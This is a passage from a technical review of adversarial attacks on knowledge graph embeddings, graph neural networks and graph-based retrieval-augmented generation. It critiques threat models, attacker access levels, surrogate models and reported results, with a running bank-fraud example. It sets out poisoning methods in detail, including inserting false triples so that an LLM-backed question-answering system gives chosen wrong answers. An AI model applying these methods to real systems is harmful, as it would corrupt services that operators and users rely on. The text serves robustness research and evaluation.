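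An attacker without the vectors can look for patterns that any reasonable model would learn from the graph. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) does this with AnyBURL, which samples paths from a knowledge graph and turns them into logical rules. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) gives a simple example of such a rule. From paths such as (Alice, lives_in, Netherlands) and (Netherlands, language_is, Dutch), the program can learn that people speak the language of the country they live in. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of its predictions that are correct. If this rule made 200 predictions and 160 of them were in the graph, its confidence would be 0.8.

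To attack the prediction that Alice speaks Dutch, the program searches the graph for triples from which its rules can derive that prediction, a form of reasoning called abduction. It scores each derivation by the confidence of its least confident rule and picks the one with the highest score. The attacker then deletes one of the triples in that derivation, such as (Alice, lives_in, Netherlands). Other triples, such as those about Alice's parents or employer, may also support the prediction, in which case the deletion weakens it only a little or not at all.

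Betz and colleagues report results on par with the best white-box attacks, and call this surprising. They partly explain it with their earlier work on combining rules with embeddings, which suggested that embedding models mostly learn regularities that such rules can also express. If that is right, the vectors store information that an attacker can read directly from the graph. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, also use rules to build an attack, but assume the attacker knows even less. Their attacker does not know which test triples matter and tries to lower the model's performance on all of them.

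*Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLM-Attack, which encodes the text of each triple with a pre-trained language model and adds information about the graph's structure from random walks. It then picks the triples that seem likely to have the most impact.

*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose which triple to delete. A filter first cuts the triples around the target down to a short list, and the model then picks one in a multiple-choice question and explains its choice. For the WN18RR target (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), it chose to delete (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish). Its stated reason was that the two triples support each other. WN18RR leaves out inverse relations such as hyponym, but when a relation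 holds in both directions, the training data can still contain the target triple in reverse, which an attacker can spot without the victim model's vectors.

### How LLMAtKGE compares with white-box attacks

Li and colleagues compared their method with PLM-Attack, AnyBURL and two white-box attacks, again with one deletion per target. The table gives the MRR after each attack.

| Attack | Access | WN18RR: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
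|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | White-box | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Influence functions | White-box | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| AnyBURL | Training data | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| PLM-Attack | Training data and text | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| LLMAtKGE | Training data and text | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

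On WN18RR, LLMAtKGE was the strongest attack against three of the four models, but against TransE it did worse than AnyBURL and both white-box attacks. On FB15k-237 it never won outright. It tied with influence functions against ConvE and was the weakest of the five attacks against DistMult. The FB15k-237 results are weak evidence about access in any case, because deleting one triple among dozens of neighbouring ones rarely changes much, and the results for all five attacks fall between 0.53 and 0.66.

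By MRR, LLMAtKGE beats both white-box attacks in three of the eight columns of results, though Li and colleagues say it surpasses white-box attacks in many cases. Its widest margin, for the ConvE model on the WN18RR graph, is due in large part to a weak baseline. Influence functions left an MRR of 0.86 there, the same as random deletion in that experiment. On the same model and graph, Bhardwaj and colleagues had reached 0.22 with influence functions and 0.17 with the distance between gradients. LLMAtKGE's 0.14 is at most a modest improvement on those results.

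The two experiments sampled their targets differently, which may account for part of the discrepancy. Bhardwaj and colleagues took triples that the model under attack ranked first. Li and colleagues accepted a triple only if all four models ranked it first, and few triples in WN18RR would qualify if their TransE was similar to the one that ranked only 15 triples first. But different targets should have changed the other baselines' results too, and on DistMult and ComplEx the results for influence functions are within 0.02 of the original ones.

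Li and colleagues' scores for the influence-function baseline look more like those of a different method, which chooses deletions by the distance between triple vectors. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used that method, it left ConvE at 0.88 on WN18RR and 0.53 on FB15k-237, and TransE at 0.62 and 0.63. Li and colleagues' baseline left ConvE at 0.86 and 0.53, and TransE at 0.59 and 0.63. Perhaps their baseline compared triple vectors. The scores aren't enough to tell, but anyone who wants to cite the ConvE comparison should rerun the baseline first.

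The choice of prompt in LLMAtKGE also raises a question about access. Li and colleagues tested prompts with and without a worked example and descriptions of the entities. On WN18RR, their main results for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE match those from the prompt with an example but no descriptions, while the TransE result matches the one from the prompt with both. With the first prompt, TransE would have stayed at 0.73, the same as after random deletion. To pick the better prompt for each victim, an attacker has to see the attack's results or have a similar model to practise on. An evaluation of a black-box attack should fix such settings in advance or tune them on a model other than the victim.

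Not every attacker will have the advantage of text. WordNet consists of English words with definitions, and Li and colleagues note that language models have probably absorbed much of it in pre-training. A bank's graph of account numbers has no such text. I expect the rule-based attack to lose less in such a graph, because AnyBURL uses only the links.

By the inclusion argument, LLMAtKGE's result of 0.21 on DistMult also limits how robust we can claim the model is against a white-box attacker with the same targets.

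### Why secret embeddings protect so little

Anyone with the training data can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim model. Sam's ring would choose an architecture such as DistMult, train it on the same facts the bank used, rank the triples around (Sam, allied_with, Joe) by cosine similarity, and get the top-ranked one removed. The ring could then use the white-box method without access to the bank's model.

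The attacker needs the surrogate to rank the candidates in the same order as the bank's model, and that order comes largely from the data. The two models' vectors will differ because training starts from random numbers, but different vectors can give the same order. For example, swapping the two positions in every DistMult vector changes the earlier target to (1, 2) and the candidates to (0.8, 2) and (−3, 6), but leaves every dot product, cosine and distance unchanged.

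The standard test of white-box attacks already depends on this. Bhardwaj and colleagues read the vectors of one model, edit the graph, and then measure the damage on a new model trained on the edited graph. By the time the attack takes effect, the stolen vectors belong to a model that is no longer in use. They serve as a very good surrogate, with the victim's exact architecture and training settings. A fall from 1.00 to 0.25 is thus evidence that influence carries over from one trained model to the next. (An operator who continues training from the old vectors, instead of starting again, would make a stolen copy more informative.)

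LLMAtKGE also contains a surrogate, although it counts as a black-box attack. Its filter uses a language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to tell true triples from false ones. The structural information they feed into it is built from TransE vectors, which can be trained on the graph without using the victim model. A black-box attacker has no access to the victim's parameters but can still build a close substitute.

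An attacker with a surrogate can do without influence estimates. WN18RR is so sparse that a typical target has fewer than ten neighbours. A ring with one alliance to hide could delete each neighbour in turn, retrain the surrogate each time, and keep the deletion that most damages the surrogate's prediction of that alliance. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this exact procedure too computationally demanding for large experiments, but a single target on a sparse graph requires only a handful of training runs. The ring would also learn in advance whether the attack is likely to work.

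Keeping the model's architecture secret still gives some protection. An attacker who doesn't know that the victim is ConvE may rely on triple vectors and do almost no harm on WN18RR. But the attacker can easily reduce the risk of a wrong guess by training several surrogates and preferring a deletion that damages all of them. Private training data is a more serious obstacle. Sam's ring can add payments to the bank's graph but can't read the rest of it, whereas contributors to an open knowledge graph can usually both add to it and read it.

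When evaluating the robustness of an embedding model, I would assume by default that the attacker has the training data but not the model's vectors. I would run AnyBURL, run the similarity and gradient attacks on surrogates of several architectures, and keep the strongest result. Adding the white-box versions takes only seconds on a graph like WN18RR, except for influence functions. A large gap between the two sets of results would more likely mean that the surrogates were poor than that hiding the vectors gives reliable protection.

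### Surrogates for graph neural networks

The same reasoning applies to graph neural networks, but the evidence is more mixed. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out which part of an attack on node features comes from the graph and which from the model. They simplify a GCN by removing its non-linear steps and allow features to change by any amount within a total budget γ. The change that moves the model's outputs furthest then has the form

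ΔX = √γ × u × w₁ᵀ

where ΔX has a row for each node and a column for each feature. The vector u divides the budget among the nodes in proportion to √d, the square root of each node's number of links, counting one to itself. A node with d = 16 therefore gets twice as large a change as a node with d = 4. The vector w₁ gives the direction of the change in feature space and depends only on the network's weights.

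An attacker who sees the graph can calculate u exactly. Only w₁ is secret, so how much secrecy helps depends on how well a surrogate model can reproduce w₁. Mafi and colleagues computed the attack on a GCN and applied it unchanged to four other architectures. On Cora-ML and PubMed, where features take continuous values, it caused 97% to 104% of the accuracy loss seen in the GCN. On graphs with binary features, it caused 21% to 69%. They attribute the drop to w₁, which the architectures no longer share on binary-feature graphs. Replacing w₁ with a random direction on those graphs made the attack no more effective than random noise.

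This is a real limit on the surrogate argument, though the attacker in this test had the wrong architecture every time. A surrogate of the right kind might recover more of w₁. (The attack, SepAttack, is also a reminder that "gradient-free" says nothing about access. It computes no gradients, but it reads w₁ from the weights of whichever model the attacker has.)

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) reports cases where attacks transfer from a surrogate model to the target and cases where they do not. A graph foundation model is pre-trained once and then used on graphs from many domains, which it first maps into a common representation. An attack on one such model, AnyGraph, transferred poorly to another, OpenGraph, even though the two build that representation from similar mathematics and so seemed plausible surrogates for each other.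 Changing 10% of Cora's links according to the attack reduced AnyGraph's performance by 25% but OpenGraph's by only 3%, no more than random changes did.

An ordinary two-layer GCN was a better surrogate for OpenGraph than a model that resembled it more closely. Kumar and Mishra trained the GCN on the same citation graphs, attacked it with the standard Metattack and PGD methods, and gave the edited graphs to OpenGraph. With 10% of the links changed, OpenGraph's accuracy on Cora fell by 16% of its original value under Metattack and 13% under PGD. It fell by only 2% under the attack they had designed around how OpenGraph processes a graph. On PubMed, with a 20% budget, PGD on the GCN caused a 63% fall, compared with 30% for the specialised attack. A failed transfer from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the victim is safe, even if the surrogate closely resembles it.

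### Query access

Some attackers can neither see the model nor train a good copy, but can send it inputs and read its outputs. For knowledge graphs, *When Confidence Turns Against You*, by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, considers a service that returns a plausibility score for any triple. The attacker scores the training triples, sorts them by score into ten equal groups, and corrupts a small share of the triples in one group by replacing the subject, relation or object at random. Converting the scores to probabilities would not hinder the attack, because only their order matters.

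In the experiments, the scores come from a surrogate model trained for 100 epochs instead of a live service. The attack therefore also works for someone who has the training graph but can't query a service, so it is hard to say how much queries would add.

Kumar and Mishra measured this more directly for ZeroG, a graph foundation model that turns nodes and classes into text embeddings and assigns each node to the most similar class. They attacked it after training, once using its gradients and once using only its output scores. Success here means the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

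| Budget | Success with gradients | Success with scores only | Share recovered | Average queries per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.148 | 73% | 343 |
| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.307 | 80% | 305 |
| 0.4 | 0.645 | 0.534 | 83% | 237 |

An attacker can easily make a few hundred queries to attack one target. The winning team in the phishing contest used 320. Attacking every paper in Cora at the same rate would take more than 600,000 queries, which could be slow or conspicuous if the service limits each user's requests.

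But the table overstates what an outsider could do. The attacker in this test sees only scores but changes the node's embedding, a list of numbers inside the model that no user can submit. Kumar and Mishra also tested an attack that a user could carry out, which swaps words in the class descriptions. On three citation graphs, its success rates were 0.32, 0.69 and 0.57, compared with 0.78, 1.00 and 1.00 for changing embeddings directly. On two social networks, it had no effect. Those word swaps were chosen with gradients, so an attacker who could submit only real text and see only output scores would probably do worse. An evaluation that grants query access should therefore specify which inputs the attacker can submit, what the service returns and how many queries it allows.

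## Setting what the attacker sees of the training data

An attacker may have different levels of access to a model and its training data. Sam's ring might have a leaked copy of the bank's payment records without knowing which model the bank runs, or a stolen model without the records. An evaluation therefore needs a separate assumption about each, and the term "black-box" usually describes only access to the model. LLMAtKGE, for example, counts as a black-box attack although it uses the complete training graph.

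Three other studies call their attackers black-box, but each gives the attacker a different view of the data. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker inspect and extend the whole knowledge graph behind a question-answering system. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei) withholds the training labels as well as the model, but lets the attacker see every link. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrowest view, limiting the attacker to the links attached directly to the targets.

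| What the attacker sees | What this allows | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph and labels | Training a surrogate on the victim's own data | An insider with the complete training set |
| Full graph, no labels | Finding the most influential nodes | Someone with the payment records but not the list of confirmed frauds |
| Part of the graph | Training a surrogate on the visible part | A ring that pools its members' bank statements |
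| Nothing, but can contribute data | Guessing which contributions will do harm | A customer who makes payments and hopes for the best |

Only some tasks have labels that are separate from the graph. In node classification, they might be a list of accounts that the bank has confirmed as fraudulent. A knowledge graph embedding learns from the triples themselves, so anyone who can read the whole graph has all the training data. For a question-answering system, the correct answers serve as labels.

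### The whole graph without labels

Ma, Ding and Mei's 2020 study asked how much an attacker can do with the links alone. The attacker adds the same small change to the features of a few nodes after the model has trained, and has to decide which nodes to change. In a GCN that averages the messages a node receives, node i influences node j through the paths between them. Leaving aside the network's weights, the strength of this influence equals the chance that someone who starts at j and follows random links stands on i after L steps, where L is the number of layers. The importance of node i is the sum of these chances over all starting points:

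I(i) = Σ [Mᴸ](j, i), summing over all nodes j

Here M(j, i) is 1/d(j) if j and i share a link or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Sam holds three accounts that have no other links. Counting each node's link to itself, Sam has d = 4 and each account has d = 2. With one layer, Sam's importance is 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75, and each account's is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. A change to Sam's features therefore has more than twice the total effect of the same change to one of the accounts.

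Ma and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, the expected rise in the model's loss from changing node i is proportional to I(i), with the same constant for every node. The proof assumes, among other things, that all nodes draw their labels from the same distribution. The attacker can therefore rank nodes by their expected effect on the loss using the links instead of the gradients a white-box attacker would use.

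Choosing nodes by this score raised the loss as predicted but caused fewer wrong predictions than expected, probably because neighbouring nodes tend to influence the same targets. A corrected version skips the neighbours of nodes it has already chosen and stops counting targets whose predictions those nodes have probably changed. The table shows accuracy on Cora after the attacker changed 1% of the nodes, without access to roughly the best-connected 10%. JKNetConcat is a seven-layer network that combines the outputs of all its layers.

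| How the attacker chose nodes | View of the links needed | GCN accuracy | JKNetConcat accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| At random | None | 81.3% | 68.8% |
| By number of links | Link counts | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| By corrected importance | All links | 78.5% | 52.7% |

The gap between random choice and the best informed choice measures how much reading the graph helped the attacker. Against the GCN, the gain was about 3 percentage points, and counting links worked as well as the full calculation. Against JKNetConcat, the gain was 16 points, and an attacker could get half of that from link counts alone. On a social network, link counts might be public follower numbers.

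Ma and colleagues describe attackers who "have access to only a subset of nodes", where access means permission to alter a node. The attacker can alter only a small part of the graph but needs to see all of it, because calculating one node's importance requires all the links within L steps, and finding the best nodes requires the importance of every candidate.

The attack also needs to know which features to change, and in which direction. Ma and colleagues computed this from the victim's gradients, averaged over all nodes, and kept only the direction of change for the top 2% of features. They argue that real attackers usually have such coarse information from experience. For example, a fraudster may well know which habits look suspicious to a bank. But the calculation uses the victim's parameters and the labels, so the accuracies in the table are for an attacker who knows a little more than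 the threat model states.

### The part of the graph around a target

Zügner and colleagues had already tested a restricted view in 2018. Their standard attacker knows all the data, which they consider reasonable for a worst case. In a separate test on Cora, they gave Nettack only a subgraph around the target, starting with its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on up to a chosen size. They trained Nettack's surrogate on this subgraph, then copied Nettack's edits into the full graph and trained a GCN on the result.

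Nettack still did considerable damage when it had access to only 10% of the graph but could edit the target directly. When it could edit only other nodes, it needed about 75% of the graph and more edits. With full knowledge, the direct attack needed the fewest edits, so an attacker can partly make up for missing data by making more edits. An indirect attack probably needs more of the graph because it affects the target less, which leaves less room for errors in the surrogate.

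A claim that an attack works with 10% of the graph means little unless the reader knows which 10% the attacker sees. This version of Cora had 2,810 nodes, with between five and six links each on average. The 281 nodes nearest a target would normally include all of its neighbours and many of theirs, which is most of what a two-layer GCN uses to classify the target. A random 10% of the links would leave the average target with fewer than one link.

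Gao and colleagues restrict the attacker's view much further. They use heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of nodes and links. In one of these, IMDB, movies are linked to their actors and directors, and the task is to predict a movie's genre. The attacker sees which actors and directors a target movie has, but not their other movies. The attacker also knows the target's true genre and the features of the target, its neighbours and some candidates for new links.

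Blackknife trains one surrogate on the links of all its targets. It then uses the surrogate's gradients to replace some of each target's links with others of the same type, so each target keeps the same number of links. This is an evasion attack, and the attacker never sees the victim model's outputs.

This attacker sees somewhat more than the links around one movie. The targets are a random 10% of all movies, and the surrogate's graph connects any two that share an actor. Gao and colleagues also give the attacker a list of candidates for new links. They rank all nodes of the required type by how similar their features are to those of the target's existing neighbours, and keep the top 5%. Making this list requires the features of all nodes of that type, not just those of the candidates.

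Gao and colleagues compared Blackknife with three other attacks on three graphs, five victim models and three budgets. Two of the other attacks, HGAttack and GHAttack, use the full graph, and the third, RL-S2V, queries the victim. Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of the 45 settings. On ACM, a graph of scientific papers, Blackknife flipped 84% of the correct predictions of one victim model, HGT, by replacing up to three links per target, while HGAttack flipped 41%.

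In the four settings that Blackknife lost, the winner had the full graph:

| Graph and victim model | Links replaced | Blackknife | Best full-graph attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, SeHGNN | 1 | 39% | 77% (HGAttack) |
| ACM, SeHGNN | 2 | 57% | 94% (HGAttack) |
| ACM, SeHGNN | 3 | 76% | 95% (HGAttack) |
| DBLP, RE-GNN | 1 | 38% | 45% (GHAttack) |

By the inclusion argument, Blackknife's 41 wins do not show that seeing part of the graph is as good as seeing all of it. The other attacks can make two separate edits for every link that Blackknife replaces, so where they lost, their search was probably poor. Against HGT, Blackknife beat random replacement by 53, 24 and 28 percentage points on ACM, IMDB and DBLP, which means that random replacement flipped about 32%, 39% and 41% of the targets. That was still better than HGAttack on IMDB and DBLP, where HGAttack flipped only 24% and 32% with the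 full graph.

Gao and colleagues do not report running Blackknife with the full graph, so we can't tell how much seeing only part of it weakens the attack. They do show that a target's immediate surroundings contain useful information. A separate model that used only these surroundings classified 92% of ACM's test papers correctly, 79% of DBLP's authors and 56% of IMDB's movies.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Blackknife cannot account for defences that clean up a graph using information the attacker cannot see, and that it needs the links and labels of a whole batch of targets. The need for a batch would be a problem for Sam's ring, whose members know their own payments and that their accounts are fraudulent. A surrogate trained only on fraudulent accounts cannot learn to tell them from legitimate ones, so the ring would also need the payment records of some honest customers.

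### Knowledge of the facts, the encoder and the reasoning operator

ROAR offers more detailed evidence on partial knowledge for knowledge graphs. It is a family of attacks on systems that answer questions by combining several facts. For example, a security analyst might ask such a system how to stop malware that targets a certain program and floods websites with traffic. The system's encoder turns the entities in the graph into vectors. Its reasoning operator starts from the vectors for the program and the type of attack, then follows relations to malware that fits both and from there to a remedy.

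Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, classified attackers by whether they know the encoder, the operator, both or neither. Each of these four kinds of attacker can add false facts to the graph, add misleading conditions to a question, or do both, which makes twelve kinds of attack. This scheme does not cover knowledge of the facts in the graph. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, added that knowledge to the classification, so an attacker can know all, some or none of the graph. They also classified knowledge of the questions that users ask, and of those used in training, separately.

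In the 2023 experiments, the attacker has a copy of the graph with some facts missing, by default 30% for the cyber-threat graph and 50% for the medical and general-knowledge graphs. The attacker knows the type of model but not its exact design, and trains a surrogate model on the incomplete copy. The attacker wants the system to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a question contains a certain pattern. In the medical graph, for example, questions about treatment that mention a sore throat should return "throat lozenges".

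Xi and colleagues measured how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared among the system's top five. On general-knowledge questions, this rate fell by less than 15 percentage points when the attacker's copy held half of the facts instead of all of them. The attacks became much weaker when the copy held less than about 30% of the medical or general-knowledge facts, or less than about 50% of the cyber-threat facts. The cyber-threat threshold may be higher because that graph has about 6 facts per entity, compared with about 66 in the medical graph, so hiding half of the facts leaves much less evidence around a typical entity.

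Guessing the wrong type of model weakened the attack more. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the rate at which the chosen answer appeared in the top five. "Bait" means misleading conditions in the question, which a malware author might create by adding behaviour to the malware for the analyst to notice.

| Question asks for | False facts, right type | False facts, wrong type | Facts and bait, right type | Facts and bait, wrong type |
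|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 50 | 14 | 66 | 34 |
| Mitigation | 55 | 22 | 68 | 40 |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 15 | 50 | 31 |
| Treatment | 76 | 50 | 87 | 59 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR remains effective when the surrogate is of a different type. That is fair for the combined attack, but the attack that only adds facts lost between 34% and 72% of its effect. Smaller errors about the model mattered much less. In the 2021 study, they varied only the length of the vectors and the depth of the networks. On questions about vulnerabilities, false facts raised the chosen answer's MRR by 0.53 with a matching surrogate, and by 0.48 and 0.50 with two mismatched surrogates.

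The thresholds for missing facts depend on which facts are missing. Xi and colleagues removed facts at random, but the facts a real attacker lacks would be clustered. An attacker might have every public report on a piece of malware and none of a security company's internal notes. A copy with 50% of the facts could therefore be useless if it lacks those around the target, while one with 20% could be enough if it covers the target well.

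### A graph that the attacker can read and extend

Zhao and colleagues studied an attacker who can read the whole graph and add to it, but sees nothing of the system that uses it. The target systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up relevant facts and pass them to a language model that writes the answer. The attacker knows the question but not the correct answer, and may insert only triples made of entities and relations already in the graph.

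The attacker first prompts GPT-4 for five wrong but plausible answers and matches them to entities in the graph. A second language model, trained on knowledge graphs, generates chains of relations that could lead to an answer. The attacker follows each chain from the entity in the question, stops one step before the end, and adds a triple that leads to a wrong answer. For a question about where *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed, one false link from Manchester to England can lead the system to answer "United Kingdom".

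The attacker adds up to 20 triples per question, and the part of the graph used for each question has about 4,200 on average. The table shows results on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 test questions. F1 combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the system gives. The random triples keep the entity in the question and the relation from an existing fact, but replace the other entity.

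| System | F1 without attack | F1 after random triples | F1 after chosen triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% |
| GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% |

RoG's much larger loss may be partly because the attacker gets candidate chains of relations from the same language model that RoG uses to plan its searches, an advantage that the threat model does not mention. The attacker therefore has a copy of an important part of the deployed system, although Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack is still black-box because the attacker never observes that system.

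Another experiment kept RoG's search but used five general-purpose language models to write the answers, and F1 still lost 36% to 44% of its original value. The three systems that search differently lost 10% to 25%. RoG's weakness therefore seems to lie mainly in its search, which the attacker can imitate almost exactly. Repeating the attack with an unrelated model would show how much this imitation helped.

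Of these tests, the one with random triples comes closest to an attacker who can contribute data without reading the graph. The random triples lowered F1 on WebQSP by at most 3 percentage points, but an attacker need not choose triples at random. About 65% of WebQSP questions need only one step, so the attacker can attach a wrong answer directly to the entity in the question. This requires knowing the names of the entities and the relation but hardly any of the other facts. An attacker who knows these names but has never seen the graph could probably do more damage than the random triples did.

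### Permission to read and permission to write

How much of the training data an attacker can see and change depends on the system. The table gives reasonable starting assumptions for outsiders.

| System | What an outsider can read | What an outsider can write |
|---|---|---|
| Openly edited knowledge base | The whole graph | New facts, and existing ones where the rules allow |
| Cyber-threat graph built from public reports | Most of the sources | Reports that the operator may turn into facts |
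| Review platform | Public reviews and profiles, but not fraud labels | Reviews from accounts the attacker controls |
| Bank's payment graph | Records of the attacker's own accounts | Payments from those accounts, and new accounts |
| Hospital records | The attacker's own record | What the attacker tells the staff |

For an openly edited knowledge base such as Wikidata, an evaluator should let the attacker see the whole graph, though editing it may be harder than reading it. Zhao and colleagues allow only insertions because many knowledge graphs require additional permissions to change or delete facts. Deletion attacks on knowledge graph embeddings therefore assume an attacker with more permissions than someone who can only add facts, even though both see the same data.

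Cyber-threat graphs are harder to classify. Companies that maintain them need new information quickly and take much of it from blogs and news sites, which attackers can also read. An attacker who publishes a false report does not directly control which triples the operator's software extracts from it. ROAR inserts its triples directly, and Xi and colleagues list the step from triples to real documents as a limitation. Operators of medical graphs rely more on curated sources, but according to the 2023 study, large graphs increasingly need third-party data too.

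A review platform most closely matches the setting where the attacker sees the graph but not the labels. Anyone can see who reviewed which product, but the platform keeps private its list of known fraudsters and features such as login locations. Fraudsters can post from their own accounts but cannot delete honest reviews. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about social networks, where an attacker may control a few bot accounts but is unlikely to control a celebrity's.

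Customers of a bank or hospital see only their own part of the graph, unless the system reveals more through its answers. Xi and colleagues describe, but did not test, how an attacker might rebuild the hidden graph behind a question-answering service. The attacker starts with a few entities, queries every relation for each of them, adds the entities that come back, and repeats. Xi and colleagues' cyber-threat graph has 178,000 entities and 23 types of relation, so copying all of it would take up to 4.1 million queries, though an attacker who needs only the part relevant to one target could stop much earlier.

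Different people can also hold the two permissions. A bank employee who can read all the payment records but is afraid to alter them could pass a copy to Sam's ring. The ring would then know what an insider knows and could make the edits a customer is permitted to make. A bank that worries about leaks should evaluate this combination, even if no single employee or customer has both permissions.

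## Restricting edits to the target's neighbourhood

An attacker who can edit a graph can rarely edit all of it. Sam's ring can create facts about Sam and Sam's accounts but not about strangers, so an evaluation needs a rule for which edits the attacker can make. Most attacks on knowledge graph embeddings restrict edits to the target's neighbourhood. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow one edit per target and define the neighbourhood as the triples that have the same subject or the same object as the target. To lower the rank of (Sam, allied_with, Joe), their attacker may delete or add one such triple.

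### Definitions of the neighbourhood

Bhardwaj and colleagues define the neighbourhood more broadly in their formula than in their wording. The formula accepts every triple that has Sam or Joe as subject or object, including the reverse triple (Joe, allied_with, Sam). They seem to have used the formula, since in their analysis of TransE the most influential triple for a target (s, has_part, o) has the form (s₁, has_part, s), with the target's subject as its object.

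Earlier attacks used narrower sets. CRIAGE, which Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh introduced in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (2019), is limited to triples that have the target's object as their object. The Direct attack, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019), edits triples that have the target's subject as their subject. The table applies each rule to the target (Sam, allied_with, Joe).

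| Triple to edit | Bhardwaj and colleagues, wording | Bhardwaj and colleagues, formula | Direct | CRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Sam, holds, Account 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (Mia, allied_with, Joe) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| (Joe, allied_with, Sam) | No | Yes | No | No |
| (Joe, holds, Account 2) | No | Yes | No | No |
| (Account 1, pays, Account 2) | No | No | No | No |

The triple in the last row mentions neither Sam nor Joe. Zhang and colleagues call a change to such a triple an indirect edit. It changes facts about a proxy entity, here Account 1, and the effect has to spread to Sam through the links between them.

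The row for the reverse triple shows how much the choice of rule can matter. LLMAtKGE deleted the reverse triple in its attack on the link between "feverish" and "pyrexia". The rules for Direct and CRIAGE both forbid that deletion, so a weaker result under either would not show that the model was more robust or the attack worse.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reran the earlier attacks with a common neighbourhood and extended Direct to cover the target's object as well. Their scores for Direct and CRIAGE are for these adapted versions, not the attacks as first published.

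*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* compares several methods, each under its own rules, on 50 FB15k-237 triples that ComplEx ranked first. After one deletion per target, the MRR was 0.97 with CRIAGE and 0.88 with Kelpie, which searches only the triples around the target's subject. The gap could mean that Kelpie estimates influence better, or that the triples around the subject matter more than those around the object. When allowed to delete up to four triples, Kelpie lowered the MRR to 0.82 and deleted 3.9 on average.

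Rules for adding false facts can also limit how far the other entity in the fact is from the target. Li and colleagues draw candidate entities from within three hops of the target so that the false facts are relevant but still misleading.

### Why a local search is easier

A typical target in WN18RR has fewer than ten neighbouring triples, so the restriction leaves the attacker a handful of possible deletions out of 86,835. Additions remain harder to search. In YAGO3-10, a general-knowledge graph with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, fixing the object of the false triple reduces the options from about 560 billion to 4.5 million, which is still too many to try one by one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead search for the most damaging vector and use a trained network to translate it back into a real subject and relation. Most of the false facts they find give the object the wrong type. In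 the bank's graph, for example, (Account 2, pays, Joe) would wrongly treat Joe as an account.

The restriction also makes an edit's effect easier to estimate. Because every candidate in CRIAGE touches the target's object, Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that only the object's vector changes. With 200 numbers per entity, the Hessian then has 40,000 entries, compared with 66 trillion for a full DistMult model of WN18RR. They checked this shortcut on two small graphs by deleting each neighbouring triple and retraining. The rank correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.94 on one graph and 0.99 on the other, where 1 means the same order. Full influence functions scored 0.99 on both. However, the shortcut cannot assess distant edits, because those act through vectors it holds fixed.

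A deletion's location also helps predict whether it does harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared deleting one random triple near each target with deleting one from anywhere in the graph. The table gives the MRR after each type of deletion, compared with 1.00 before.

| Model | WN18RR, near | WN18RR, anywhere | FB15k-237, near | FB15k-237, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
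| ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ConvE | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| TransE | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On WN18RR, randomly deleting triples that share an entity with the target does more damage than randomly deleting triples from the whole graph. Choosing well among those neighbouring triples matters much more, since the best deletions lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.25. On FB15k-237, the location of the deletions made almost no difference, and most of the fall in MRR probably comes from retraining the model.

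Staying near the target helps an attacker less when adding triples than when deleting them. On WN18RR, a random false triple near the target did no more harm than one elsewhere to DistMult, ComplEx or ConvE, whose MRRs all stayed at 0.97 or above. Bhardwaj and colleagues did somewhat more damage by adding a copy of the most influential neighbouring triple, with the entity outside the target replaced by the one most dissimilar to it in the graph. If (Sam, holds, Account 1) were the most influential, the attacker would add a false triple in which Sam holds the entity least like Account 1. This lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.89, whereas deletions lowered it to 0.25.

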